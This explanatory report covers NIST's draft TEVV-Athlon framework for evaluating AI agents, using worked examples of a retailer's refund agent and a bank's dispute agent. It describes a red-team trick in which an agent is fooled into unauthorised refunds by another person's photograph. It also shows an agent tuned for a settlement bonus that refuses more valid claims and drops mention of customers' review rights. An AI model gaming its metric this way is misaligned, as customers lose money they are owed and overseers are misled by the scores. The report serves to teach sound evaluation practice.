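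Requiring 3,000 clean cases can also lead the retailer to reject an agent that meets its objective. An agent with a true rate of 1 unauthorised refund in 2,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without one. The retailer can reduce this risk by testing more cases and allowing a few failures.

| Unauthorised refunds allowed | Cases needed to support a rate below 0.1% | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 passes | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
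|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

Under each of these rules, an agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing. The retailer has to choose its rule before testing. If it planned for 3,000 cases but were to extend the test to 4,750 and apply the second rule whenever it saw one unauthorised refund, that chance would rise to about 7.6%.

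The retailer decides on 3,000 clean cases, starting with a batch of 300. The batch is too small to support the limit, but it gives a decent estimate of how many requests the agent settles. It also screens out bad agents early, because an agent that makes unauthorised refunds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of making at least one in 300 cases.

### Apply and measure: running the Events

The retailer now fixes the version of the agent and runs the first batch. It gets these invented results:

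- The agent correctly settles 255 of the 300 requests (85%) without staff, and passes 39 to staff.
- It wrongly refuses six (2%).
- It makes no unauthorised refund.

A count of zero unauthorised refunds is reliable only if the Tools can recognise one. Software can tell that a payment was too large, but a reviewer has to judge whether a photograph shows a broken lamp. The retailer could test its reviewers by adding 50 requests with refunds that clearly break the rules and counting how many they catch. If they catch 40, or 80%, 3,000 cases with no reported problem would support only a rate below 0.125%. The retailer would need 3,750 such cases to support a rate below 0.1%.

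Suppose the 20 people on the red team make 400 attempts to get money they aren't owed, and six succeed by sending a picture of someone else's broken lamp. Adding these attempts to the replay and reporting six unauthorised refunds in 700 cases would be a mistake, because the replay is a sample of ordinary requests and everyone on the red team was trying to cheat.

To estimate the annual effect, the retailer has to guess how many requests would be attacks like these. If 0.5% were, there would be 500 a year, and at a success rate of 1.5% the agent would make seven or eight unauthorised refunds. If the trick spread online and 5% of requests were attacks, it would make 75, which is three-quarters of the annual allowance. The retailer should report the estimate as a range, because the test measures only the success rate and not the number of attacks.

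The retailer will also want to fix the weakness, perhaps by having software reject pictures that already appear on the web. Because the fix changes the system, the retailer should then repeat the first batch, with new cases if the vendor has seen the old ones.

### Synthesise and interrogate: what the retailer may conclude

The same 300 cases give strong evidence on only one of the objectives. For requests settled, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 89%, so the retailer can reasonably conclude that the agent meets the 80% target on requests like last year's. The wrongful refusal rate was exactly 2%, which is the limit, but its interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the retailer can't yet tell whether the agent's true rate is above or below the limit.

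The retailer may conclude that the rate of unauthorised refunds is probably below about 1%, but not that the agent meets its limit of 0.1%. At 100,000 requests a year, there could be as many as about 1,000 unauthorised refunds, ten times the allowance, or close to none, and the test is too small to distinguish between the two.

At $25 an hour, the 5,000 hours of staff time that the agent saves are worth about $125,000 a year. If the average refund is $60, 100 unauthorised refunds would cost $6,000 and 1,000 would cost $60,000, nearly half of the saving. The agent would probably pay for itself even in the worst case. The retailer might therefore decide that its limit is stricter than necessary, but a loophole that costs $60,000 in the first year could cost much more once people share it. If the retailer relaxes the limit, it should record that it did so after seeing the results.

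Marks suggests four questions to answer before anyone relies on the results, and they suit this stage well.

- **What were we trying to learn?** Whether the agent can issue refunds without staff approval. A high settlement rate doesn't answer that.
- **Why did we choose these measurements?** The payment checks follow directly from the definition of an unauthorised refund. The choice of five attempts for repeatability is more arbitrary, and the retailer should say so.
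- **What assumptions or limitations affected the results?** The retailer assumed that the cases were independent and that its reviewers could recognise a bad refund. If 50 of the 300 requests concerned the same faulty kettle, it had less evidence than it thought.
- **What didn't we test?** The replay contains no requests about products that the retailer began selling this year, and nothing from customers who have learned how to handle the agent.

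The last two answers concern the gap between the test set and future requests. Like generalised accuracy, the 3/n figure applies to a wider population, so it holds only if the 300 cases are a fair sample of the requests the agent will receive.

Marks also notes that many organisations will get an evaluation report from a vendor instead of running every test themselves. If a vendor's brochure advertises 300 test cases without an unauthorised refund, the retailer can use the same arithmetic, dividing 3 by 300, to see that the claim is compatible with a rate of nearly 1%.

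### Getting from 1% to 0.1%

The retailer could test another 2,700 cases, but combining testing with verification would take less work. Three of its four kinds of unauthorised refund involve no judgement. The retailer can make the refund tool pay only the card used to buy the item, cap the amount at the price paid, and require a warehouse scan showing that the item came back in time. A programmer can check these rules directly, as with the bank's $200 limit.

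That leaves damage claims. Suppose they make up 20% of requests. If every other kind of unauthorised refund is impossible, a limit of 1 per 1,000 requests allows 1 per 200 damage claims (20% of 1 in 200 is 1 in 1,000). To support that rate, the retailer needs about 600 damage claims with no unauthorised refunds, a result that would have about a 5% chance if the true rate were 1 in 200 (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). If 60 of the first 300 cases were damage claims, it needs 540 more, instead of 2,700 more requests of all kinds.

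The shortcut relies on the share of damage claims staying at 20%. If that share doubled because customers learned that such claims are easier to win, an unchanged agent could make twice as many unauthorised refunds, so the retailer should track the share after launch.

Sending every damage claim to staff would remove the risk but conflict with the first objective. If the agent correctly settled 45 of the 60 damage claims in the batch, sending them all to staff would leave it settling only 210 of 300 requests, or 70%. The retailer put the limit on unauthorised refunds at the top of its list, so it might accept the lower rate for a while.

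The retailer could also start using the agent with staff approving each refund before it is paid. At 100,000 requests a year, 3,000 requests arrive in about 11 days. If 60% end in a refund, staff have 1,800 to approve, which takes 60 hours at two minutes each. Each request would be a test case from a real customer, which deals with most of the doubts about last year's sample. But staff who find nothing wrong in the first 500 refunds may stop looking carefully. To check whether they are still paying attention, the retailer could add a few invented requests with obvious faults, as it did for its reviewers.

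After 3,000 such requests with no unauthorised refund, and with a reasonable allowance for what staff miss, the retailer could let the agent issue refunds alone. The evidence would apply to this version of the agent, this mix of requests and these refund rules. If the vendor replaced the model, the retailer would have to decide which Events to run again. It would probably start with the replay, because that can run overnight.

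### Comments on the draft

NIST invited input on any aspect of the draft, and on six matters in particular:

1. The definitions and uses of testing, evaluation, verification, validation and other measurement terms.
2. The method's flexibility and scope, and how well it applies to different systems and contexts.
3. Any kinds of TEVV that it doesn't adequately address.
4. Its usefulness for developing new kinds of TEVV, and for new or emerging AI systems.
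5. Anything to clarify, revise, remove or expand.
6. Concepts, provisions, examples or supporting materials to add.

The first item shows that NIST hasn't settled its vocabulary, even though its 2025 outline for a general standard has a table defining all four terms. The third and fourth matter most for agents. Commenters on the 2025 outline wanted NIST to pay more attention to problems nobody has listed in advance. The same request would make sense here, because the retailer discovered the photograph trick only through red teaming.

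The retailer's arithmetic suggests another addition under the sixth item, a short table of the number of cases needed for different limits. Without it, a company could follow all four stages carefully, run 300 cases and wrongly believe that it had shown its agent to be safe. The table wouldn't commit NIST to any particular limit.

NIST wanted to hear from organisations that had run evaluations and from people who use the reports, such as business decision-makers and procurement specialists. It said it might release the comments, but doesn't seem to have done so by early December 2026.

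Few people seem to have responded in public. The notices from ANSI and UMBC mostly restate NIST's announcement. Marks regards the method's flexibility as part of its value and warns compliance departments against trying to correct it. He also expects pressure to standardise the method, because auditors want evidence and executives want results they can understand, which he considers reasonable.

Marks is probably right that a universal list of tests would serve the retailer badly, since most of the tests would have nothing to do with refunds. But if two vendors use the framework's flexibility to build their own TEVV-Athlons, with different Blocks and different definitions of "settled", the retailer can't compare their results. It would have to run its own Events on both agents, or give both vendors its definitions and ask them to report against those.

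Marks draws on long experience of technology risk assessments, but not on a trial of the method. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether applying a TEVV-Athlon to a real system leads to better decisions than a simpler assessment. The retailer benefited mainly from writing definitions and doing calculations before testing, which a careful organisation could do without the new terms.

### Status in December 2026

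NIST doesn't seem to have revised AI 200-2 by early December 2026, two months after comments closed. Its web page on measurement and evaluation showed no new version on 4 December, but that is weak evidence because the page didn't list the August draft either.

A revision of the TEVV-Athlon draft may also appear under another name, so it is safer to search for its title as well as its number. NIST's November taxonomy of attacks, for example, is a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report numbered SP 2400-102, in line with the government's change of terminology.

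## Why it is hard to fit an assessment to an organisation's objectives

The retailer with the refund agent could turn its objectives into numbers, had a contract that let it test the agent, and had staff who could check hundreds of cases. Many organisations lack at least one of these advantages. Much of the evidence about what happens then comes from US federal agencies, which have been legally required to set goals and measure results since 1993.

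### Objectives that conflict or leave people out

That duty comes from the Government Performance and Results Act. It resembles the start of a TEVV-Athlon, because each agency picks its own goals and measures of success. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how agencies have used the Act. One problem is that it lets them set each measure in isolation, so they don't have to say what should happen when two goals conflict.

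The Social Security Administration's plan, for example, sets a headline customer service target of processing initial disability claims in 215 days, and the agency relies on automation to reduce the backlog. A separate goal covers accuracy, but the agency tracks it through overall rates of overpayment and underpayment. If an automated tool sped up claims and introduced new mistakes, the agency would see the faster processing straight away but would have no measure linking the mistakes to the tool.

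The bank's objectives conflict too. If its agent demands more evidence before it pays, it will pay fewer strangers but wrongly refuse more customers. Suppose a lenient rule leads to 10 wrong payments and 40 wrongful refusals in every 10,000 disputes, and a strict rule leads to 4 and 90. The strict rule prevents six wrong payments but adds 50 wrongful refusals, about eight for each wrong payment prevented. A test can supply those figures, but managers have to decide whether eight is too many. They should decide before the test, while they don't know which vendor's agent their decision will favour.

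Some of the people who bear the cost have no say in that decision. When a cardholder wins a dispute, the merchant often pays. An agent that accepted every cardholder's claim would please customers and cost the bank little, so the bank could meet all its own objectives without noticing the harm to honest shops.

Ho and colleagues found something similar at the Department of Homeland Security, which uses a system to flag travellers and cargo as potential threats. In its business case for the system, the department reported the system's uptime, the number of shipments examined, the savings from retiring old equipment, the value of drugs seized and the number of travellers denied boarding. It beat its target on every measure, but none covered accuracy or false alarms. A traveller stopped by mistake would presumably have counted towards the number denied boarding.

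The usual remedy is to let affected people help set the objectives, as the civil rights groups that commented on NIST's drafts wanted. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, says it has been difficult to involve a wide range of professions because conversations often became too technical for others to follow, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). Consultation can also weaken an assessment. In the experience of Ho and colleagues, agencies that try to accommodate many groups' priorities often end up with low-stakes questions that are easy to answer.

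The bank could probably get most of the benefit by asking outsiders a narrower question: what could this agent do to you that we wouldn't notice? Merchants would mention unfair refunds, and the bank could add a measure for them. Some answers won't lead to a measure because, according to NIST's 2025 outline, certain requirements can't become testable criteria. In those cases, the bank would at least know about the gap and could watch for complaints.

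### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to Marks, NIST discusses the law in the TEVV-Athlon draft and warns that tuning a system to do well on a particular benchmark may reveal little about its real-world performance.

A measure is useful because it normally rises and falls with something harder to observe. Once people have a reason to raise the score, they will find changes that raise it whether or not the thing it is meant to track improves. Suppose the bank counts a dispute as settled if the agent closes it and the customer doesn't reopen it within 30 days, and pays the vendor a bonus for settling 80%. The vendor tries several versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one with the highest score. With those instructions, the agent refuses more doubtful claims, and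 its emails no longer mention that customers can ask for a review.

| Out of 1,000 disputes | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by the agent | 800 | 840 |
| Reopened within 30 days | 30 | 20 |
| **Counted as settled** | **770 (77%)** | **820 (82%)** |
| Wrongly refused | 40 | 80 |
| Closed with the correct outcome | 760 | 760 |

The vendor earns its bonus, the agent reaches the correct outcome as often as before, and twice as many customers lose money they are owed. This can happen without bad faith, because the vendor only picked the version that did best on the bank's chosen measure.

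NIST's advice to combine several complementary methods can help here, but only if the methods don't all miss the same errors. If the bank added a customer satisfaction survey, it might still miss the problem, because the survey, like the count of reopened disputes, depends on customers noticing a mistake. A customer who believes a wrongful refusal was correct has no reason to complain about it. Staff who judged a random sample of closed disputes without seeing the agent's decision would find that the share of wrongful refusals had risen from 5% to 9.5%.

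Leaving at least one measure out of the contract also helps. If the bank also based the vendor's pay on the staff review, the vendor would start studying what the reviewers tend to accept.

An organisation that sets its own targets can set easy ones. When Congress tried to connect agencies' results with their budgets, agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet, according to research that Ho and colleagues cite. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in 164 days in 2023 but took 218, and its target for 2025 was 215. The new target may be realistic, but an agency that reported only whether it had met its targets could appear to improve a lot while providing almost the same service.

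A TEVV-Athlon has the same weakness, since the organisation that wants to use the system also decides what counts as good enough. The bank could reduce the temptation by having its risk department set the limits and by recording both the old and new figures whenever a limit changes.

### Will the framework become a checklist?

Marks has learned from assessing technology risks that an organisation can become very good at proving it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. The questions become boxes to tick, and finishing the process becomes almost as important as learning from it. He thinks companies may treat the TEVV-Athlon the same way and start asking whether a system has "passed TEVV".

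This is one consultant's opinion about a draft that hardly anyone has used, but the history of the 1993 Act supports it. Some agencies used the Act for serious planning, and others treated it as paperwork. Congress amended the Act in 2010 to encourage managers to use the data in decisions. Later surveys by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that agencies had recently evaluated only a minority of programmes and that managers' use of the data had changed little.

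The comparison isn't exact, because agencies had to file plans, while the TEVV-Athlon is voluntary. A company that doesn't want to learn about its AI system can skip the exercise. The risk will grow if customers or regulators begin to require a TEVV-Athlon, as has happened with some of NIST's security guidance.

Before testing, the bank could write down which results would stop the launch. If its managers can't think of any, or would launch regardless, the assessment is only paperwork. A checklist that gave the number of test cases needed for each limit would still be useful.

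### Contracts that forbid testing

A prominent law school with experts on AI governance and a standing committee on AI nearly signed a contract that barred it from any "test or review" of a new AI platform. A fast-growing start-up had offered the school one of the platform's first academic licences. The clause was removed after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues, who describe the case without naming the school or the company, suggest that the restriction may have been standard wording that the vendor included by default.

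This single anonymous case shows that a buyer with every reason to look for such a clause can almost miss it, and may get it removed simply by objecting. It can't show how common such clauses are.

Federal agencies have more protection than private buyers. Federal purchasing rules already give the government a right to inspect and test what it buys. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, told them that their AI contracts must allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation. It also ruled out terms that stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how a vendor tested its system or what it found. Ho and colleagues point out that the word "internally" leaves some doubt about whether agencies may share results with outside evaluators they hire. They think agencies should be free to do so, and want lawmakers to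 consider making bans on testing unenforceable in contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. A later administration could withdraw the OMB guidance.

The government can also write its own clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, has drafted one that would give the government the right to evaluate contractors' AI for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Even with that right, the government would still have to decide what to test for, and a contractor might well disagree with it about what counts as ideological.

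None of this protects the bank, which has to negotiate for itself. Vendors have some legitimate worries, since a rival could pose as a customer to study the product, or a buyer could publish an unfair comparison. The bank could meet those worries by agreeing not to publish its results, while insisting on the rest:

- It may test the agent at any time, and hire outsiders to do so.
- It receives the agent's complete logs and advance notice of any change of model.
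- It may show the results to its regulators.

Ho and colleagues advise buyers to treat test suites, error analyses and quality plans as part of the product. A large bank can probably insist on this, but a credit union with 40 employees may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Outside evaluators have the same problem with AI developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, and potential conflicts of interest. In late September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge at the White House to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and while it may give the bank better information about the model inside its agent, it doesn't give the bank any right to test the agent.

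### What an evaluation report must contain

A buyer that can't run every test has to rely on someone else's report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a report needs in a five-part framework. The researchers started with 748 papers on AI evaluation, extracted 730 recommendations from the 52 that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards, and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists from nine organisations. The last column of the table applies the five parts to the vendor's claim that its agent resolves 94% of disputes correctly.

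| Part of the report | What it covers | What the bank would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Goals, the concept tested, the context and the argument for validity | Whether "correctly" means what the rules require or what staff decided |
| Before execution | Protocol, scoring, held-out data and checks for contamination | Whether the vendor tuned the agent on the disputes it then reported |
| Execution | Logs, settings and any changes made during the run | Which model, tools and spending limit the vendor used |
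| Lifecycle | Access to the data, later use and maintenance | Whether the bank can see the test cases, and whether anyone updates them |
| Reporting and publication | Transparency, and whether others can repeat the result | Who ran the test, and whether anyone else got a similar figure |

The researchers then built software that collects published results and flags what is missing. It traces each score to the exact subset and scoring rule used, because a benchmark's name alone is often ambiguous. In their example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, is its accuracy on one part of a smaller version called MATH-500.

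The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and over 100,000 results. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Every entry for an agent benchmark lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Those limits, such as the budget for each task, can greatly change an agent's score.

Independent confirmation is also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. More than one organisation had reported on the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those (52%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Developer-only results were most common for agent benchmarks, at about 15%, compared with under 1% for safety benchmarks.

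Some of these figures probably make the underlying practice look worse than it is. A setting missing from the collection may be in a paper that the software didn't read. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the framework calls for, but the software had matching background records for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and the others would score badly however good their papers were. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, two honest testers could easily get scores 5 points apart. However, these problems don't easily explain the complete absence of run limits for agents.

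The study covers public benchmark results, while the bank will mostly receive private reports from vendors, which could be better or worse. The researchers don't grade anyone or require every field, partly because developers have tended not to adopt forms they must fill in by hand. The bank is in a stronger position because it can make the missing information a condition of the purchase.

### Cost and expertise

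An organisation that has the right to test may still lack the staff to do it. Ho and colleagues report that the US Treasury has over 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators, after it failed to get funding for a central team. Other agencies told GAO that they lacked staff, knowledge of methods and independence.

The effect on AI is visible in the agencies' own documents. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 uses of AI that affected people's rights, including facial recognition and the screening of travellers, but its 2025 evaluation plan includes none of them. Ho and colleagues also looked at the latest plans of seven other agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the Department of Justice, and found no mention of evaluating AI. Agencies may run tests that they leave out of these plans, so the omissions don't prove that nobody checked the systems.

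Ho and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of federal agencies by the consulting firm ICF, which found that 41% were running small AI pilots, 16% were scaling up and 8% were seeing results from mature programmes. Private organisations can be just as informal. A leading US law firm spent more than a year piloting a custom AI assistant, apparently without rigorous measures of whether it made lawyers more productive.

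These figures cover AI in general, and agents are likely to be harder to assess. Anka Reuel, one of the researchers behind *Evaluation Cards*, told NPR that each step from a model to a whole system to several agents adds sources of variation to the result.

One way to reduce the cost is to divide the work by expertise. Bogen thinks developers are probably better at measuring systems than many of the organisations that deploy them, even if they can't foresee every use. The vendor could build the simulated payment system and the scoring software, and the bank could supply the disputes, the rules and the correct answers. The bank should keep some of the disputes to itself so that the vendor can't tune the agent on all of them.

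Another way is to match the effort to the stakes. Ho and colleagues propose three levels: a few regular performance measures for every AI project, continuous quality checks done largely by vendors, and rigorous pilots or randomised trials for the most important systems. In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases the AI handles, so any difference in results between those cases and the rest is probably due to the AI.

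A trial in Colorado's benefits administration illustrates why the control group matters. Staff used a generative AI tool to help establish the facts of a claim. They liked it, and results were better than in the past. But the tool didn't save time compared with the control group, although it may have made reviewers' decisions more consistent. From staff feedback and last year's figures alone, the agency would probably have concluded that the tool was saving time.

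A trial needn't be expensive if the bank cares about an average. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, each group needs about 16s²/d² cases, where s is the standard deviation and d is the difference. If disputes take staff 20 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 15, and the bank wants to detect a saving of two minutes, it needs about 900 disputes in each group.

Detecting a difference in rare harms takes a much larger trial. Suppose staff pay the wrong person in one case in 4,000 and the agent does so in one case in 2,000. The corresponding formula for two rates p and q, 8(p + q)/(p − q)², gives about 96,000 disputes in each group. The bank should use a trial to find out whether the agent saves time, and rely on rules in the refund tool to prevent wrong payments.

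### Common tests and tailored tests

Suppose the bank reports that its agent settles 91% of disputes, and a rival reports 84% for the same agent. The two banks have different customers and may define "settled" differently, so an outsider can't tell whether the first bank set the agent up better or had easier cases.

NIST avoids this problem in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers can't see. NIST launched AITE on 27 July 2026, 11 days before the TEVV-Athlon draft came out. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes AITE as a way to grade performance in selected areas. NIST will begin with models that handle both images and text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and plans to add more.

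Participants can join as data providers or model providers, according to MeriTalk. Data providers submit original datasets and tasks from their own fields and learn how leading models perform on them. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same measures across several fields. NIST supplies the data, metrics and scoring, and says it will keep the test data out of any model's training.

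Hiding the test data makes it harder to train a model for the test, but a developer could still submit many versions and publish only the best score, so NIST would need to limit submissions or report all of them. Buyers also can't read hidden questions to judge whether they resemble their own work, so NIST could publish a few examples and describe the rest in detail.

Tailoring an assessment can be useful because the best system on a common test may not be the best one for a particular organisation. For example, a common test might consist of 90% simple disputes and 10% disputes about subscriptions, while subscription disputes make up 40% of a bank's cases.

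| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on simple disputes | 90% | 84% |
| Success on subscription disputes | 40% | 70% |
| **Score on the common test (10% subscriptions)** | **85.0%** | **82.6%** |
| **Success at the bank (40% subscriptions)** | **70.0%** | **78.4%** |

Agent A wins the common test by 2.4 points but would do 8.4 points worse at the bank. The bank could correct for this only if the organisers published results for each type of dispute. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are very informative about anything beyond the test's settings.

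A bank that uses tailored tests can still compare two vendors' agents on its own disputes, which is the comparison a buyer needs most. It can't compare its results with another bank's, but few people inside the bank need to. Regulators do need such comparisons, as do researchers who track the field's progress and small buyers that can't afford their own tests.

| Decision | Better evidence | Reason |
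|---|---|---|
| Which three of 20 vendors to invite | Common test | It costs the bank nothing, and every system faces the same conditions |
| Whether the agent may issue refunds at this bank | Tailored test | Only the bank's own cases and limits can answer this |
| Whether a developer's new model is better than its last one | Common test | The tasks and scoring stay the same |
| Whether to keep using the agent after a year | Tailored test and monitoring | The bank's customers and fraudsters will have changed |
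| Whether agents cause more harm at some banks than at others | Common definitions of harm | Each bank can keep its own cases if they all count the same things |

An organisation could combine the two approaches by supplying data to AITE. A bank that submitted 500 settled disputes with invented customer details would learn how leading models handle its kind of case, on data that nobody could train on. This is only a possibility for now, because finance isn't among NIST's first subjects. AITE also scores models rather than complete agents, so the bank would learn little about the tools and safeguards in the vendor's agent.

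### Attempts to share the work

GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences completed more than 120 evaluations for agencies across the government after 2015. It employed experts on temporary assignment so that each agency didn't have to find its own. Ho and colleagues note that the office no longer exists.

In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards. CAISI is to help GSA evaluate models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and test AI in real federal workflows on USAi, a platform where agencies can try out models. The two also plan to write guidelines for assessments before deployment and, ExecutiveGov reports, to develop tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA promised "clear evaluation guidelines and checklists" that other agencies could use for their own missions. Such checklists could save small agencies a lot of work, provided each agency still decides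 what its system is for.

Neither organisation seems to have published any of these guidelines, checklists or tools by early December 2026. It is also unclear whether outsiders will see the test results. In February GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said that the agency owed the public some transparency about whether USAi was succeeding, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). In March a GSA spokesman didn't respond when FedScoop asked whether the agency would publish its assessments.

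For its other project, CAISI invited organisations in healthcare, financial services and education to virtual workshops on what helps or hinders their adoption of AI, including agents. MeriTalk's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Input on Barriers to AI Adoption* reports that CAISI wanted examples of both success and failure, and was particularly interested in how organisations buy, evaluate and integrate AI systems. The answers would be valuable because there is so little evidence on how companies test the agents they use.

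In May Stevie Bergman, CAISI's head of applied systems, said the centre needed to equip organisations to work out which system is best for their own uses, and that what it learned could lead to papers and guidelines, GovCIO Media reported. The project seems to have published no findings so far. NIST's web page for the workshops, *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*, says only that the team is reviewing the submissions.

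CAISI may not have the capacity to follow through. Ho and colleagues think its focus has narrowed towards national security and the capabilities of foreign models. They also point to staff turnover at NIST, where two of the eight people who wrote the ARIA pilot report had left by the time it came out. However, the GSA agreement and the sector workshops suggest that CAISI is still interested in ordinary uses of AI.

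The workshops could lead to something between a common test and a fully tailored one. US banks handle card disputes under the same federal rules, so they could agree on what counts as a settled dispute, a wrong payment and a wrongful refusal. Each bank would still choose its own limits and test on its own cases, but with shared definitions a small bank could understand a larger one's results.
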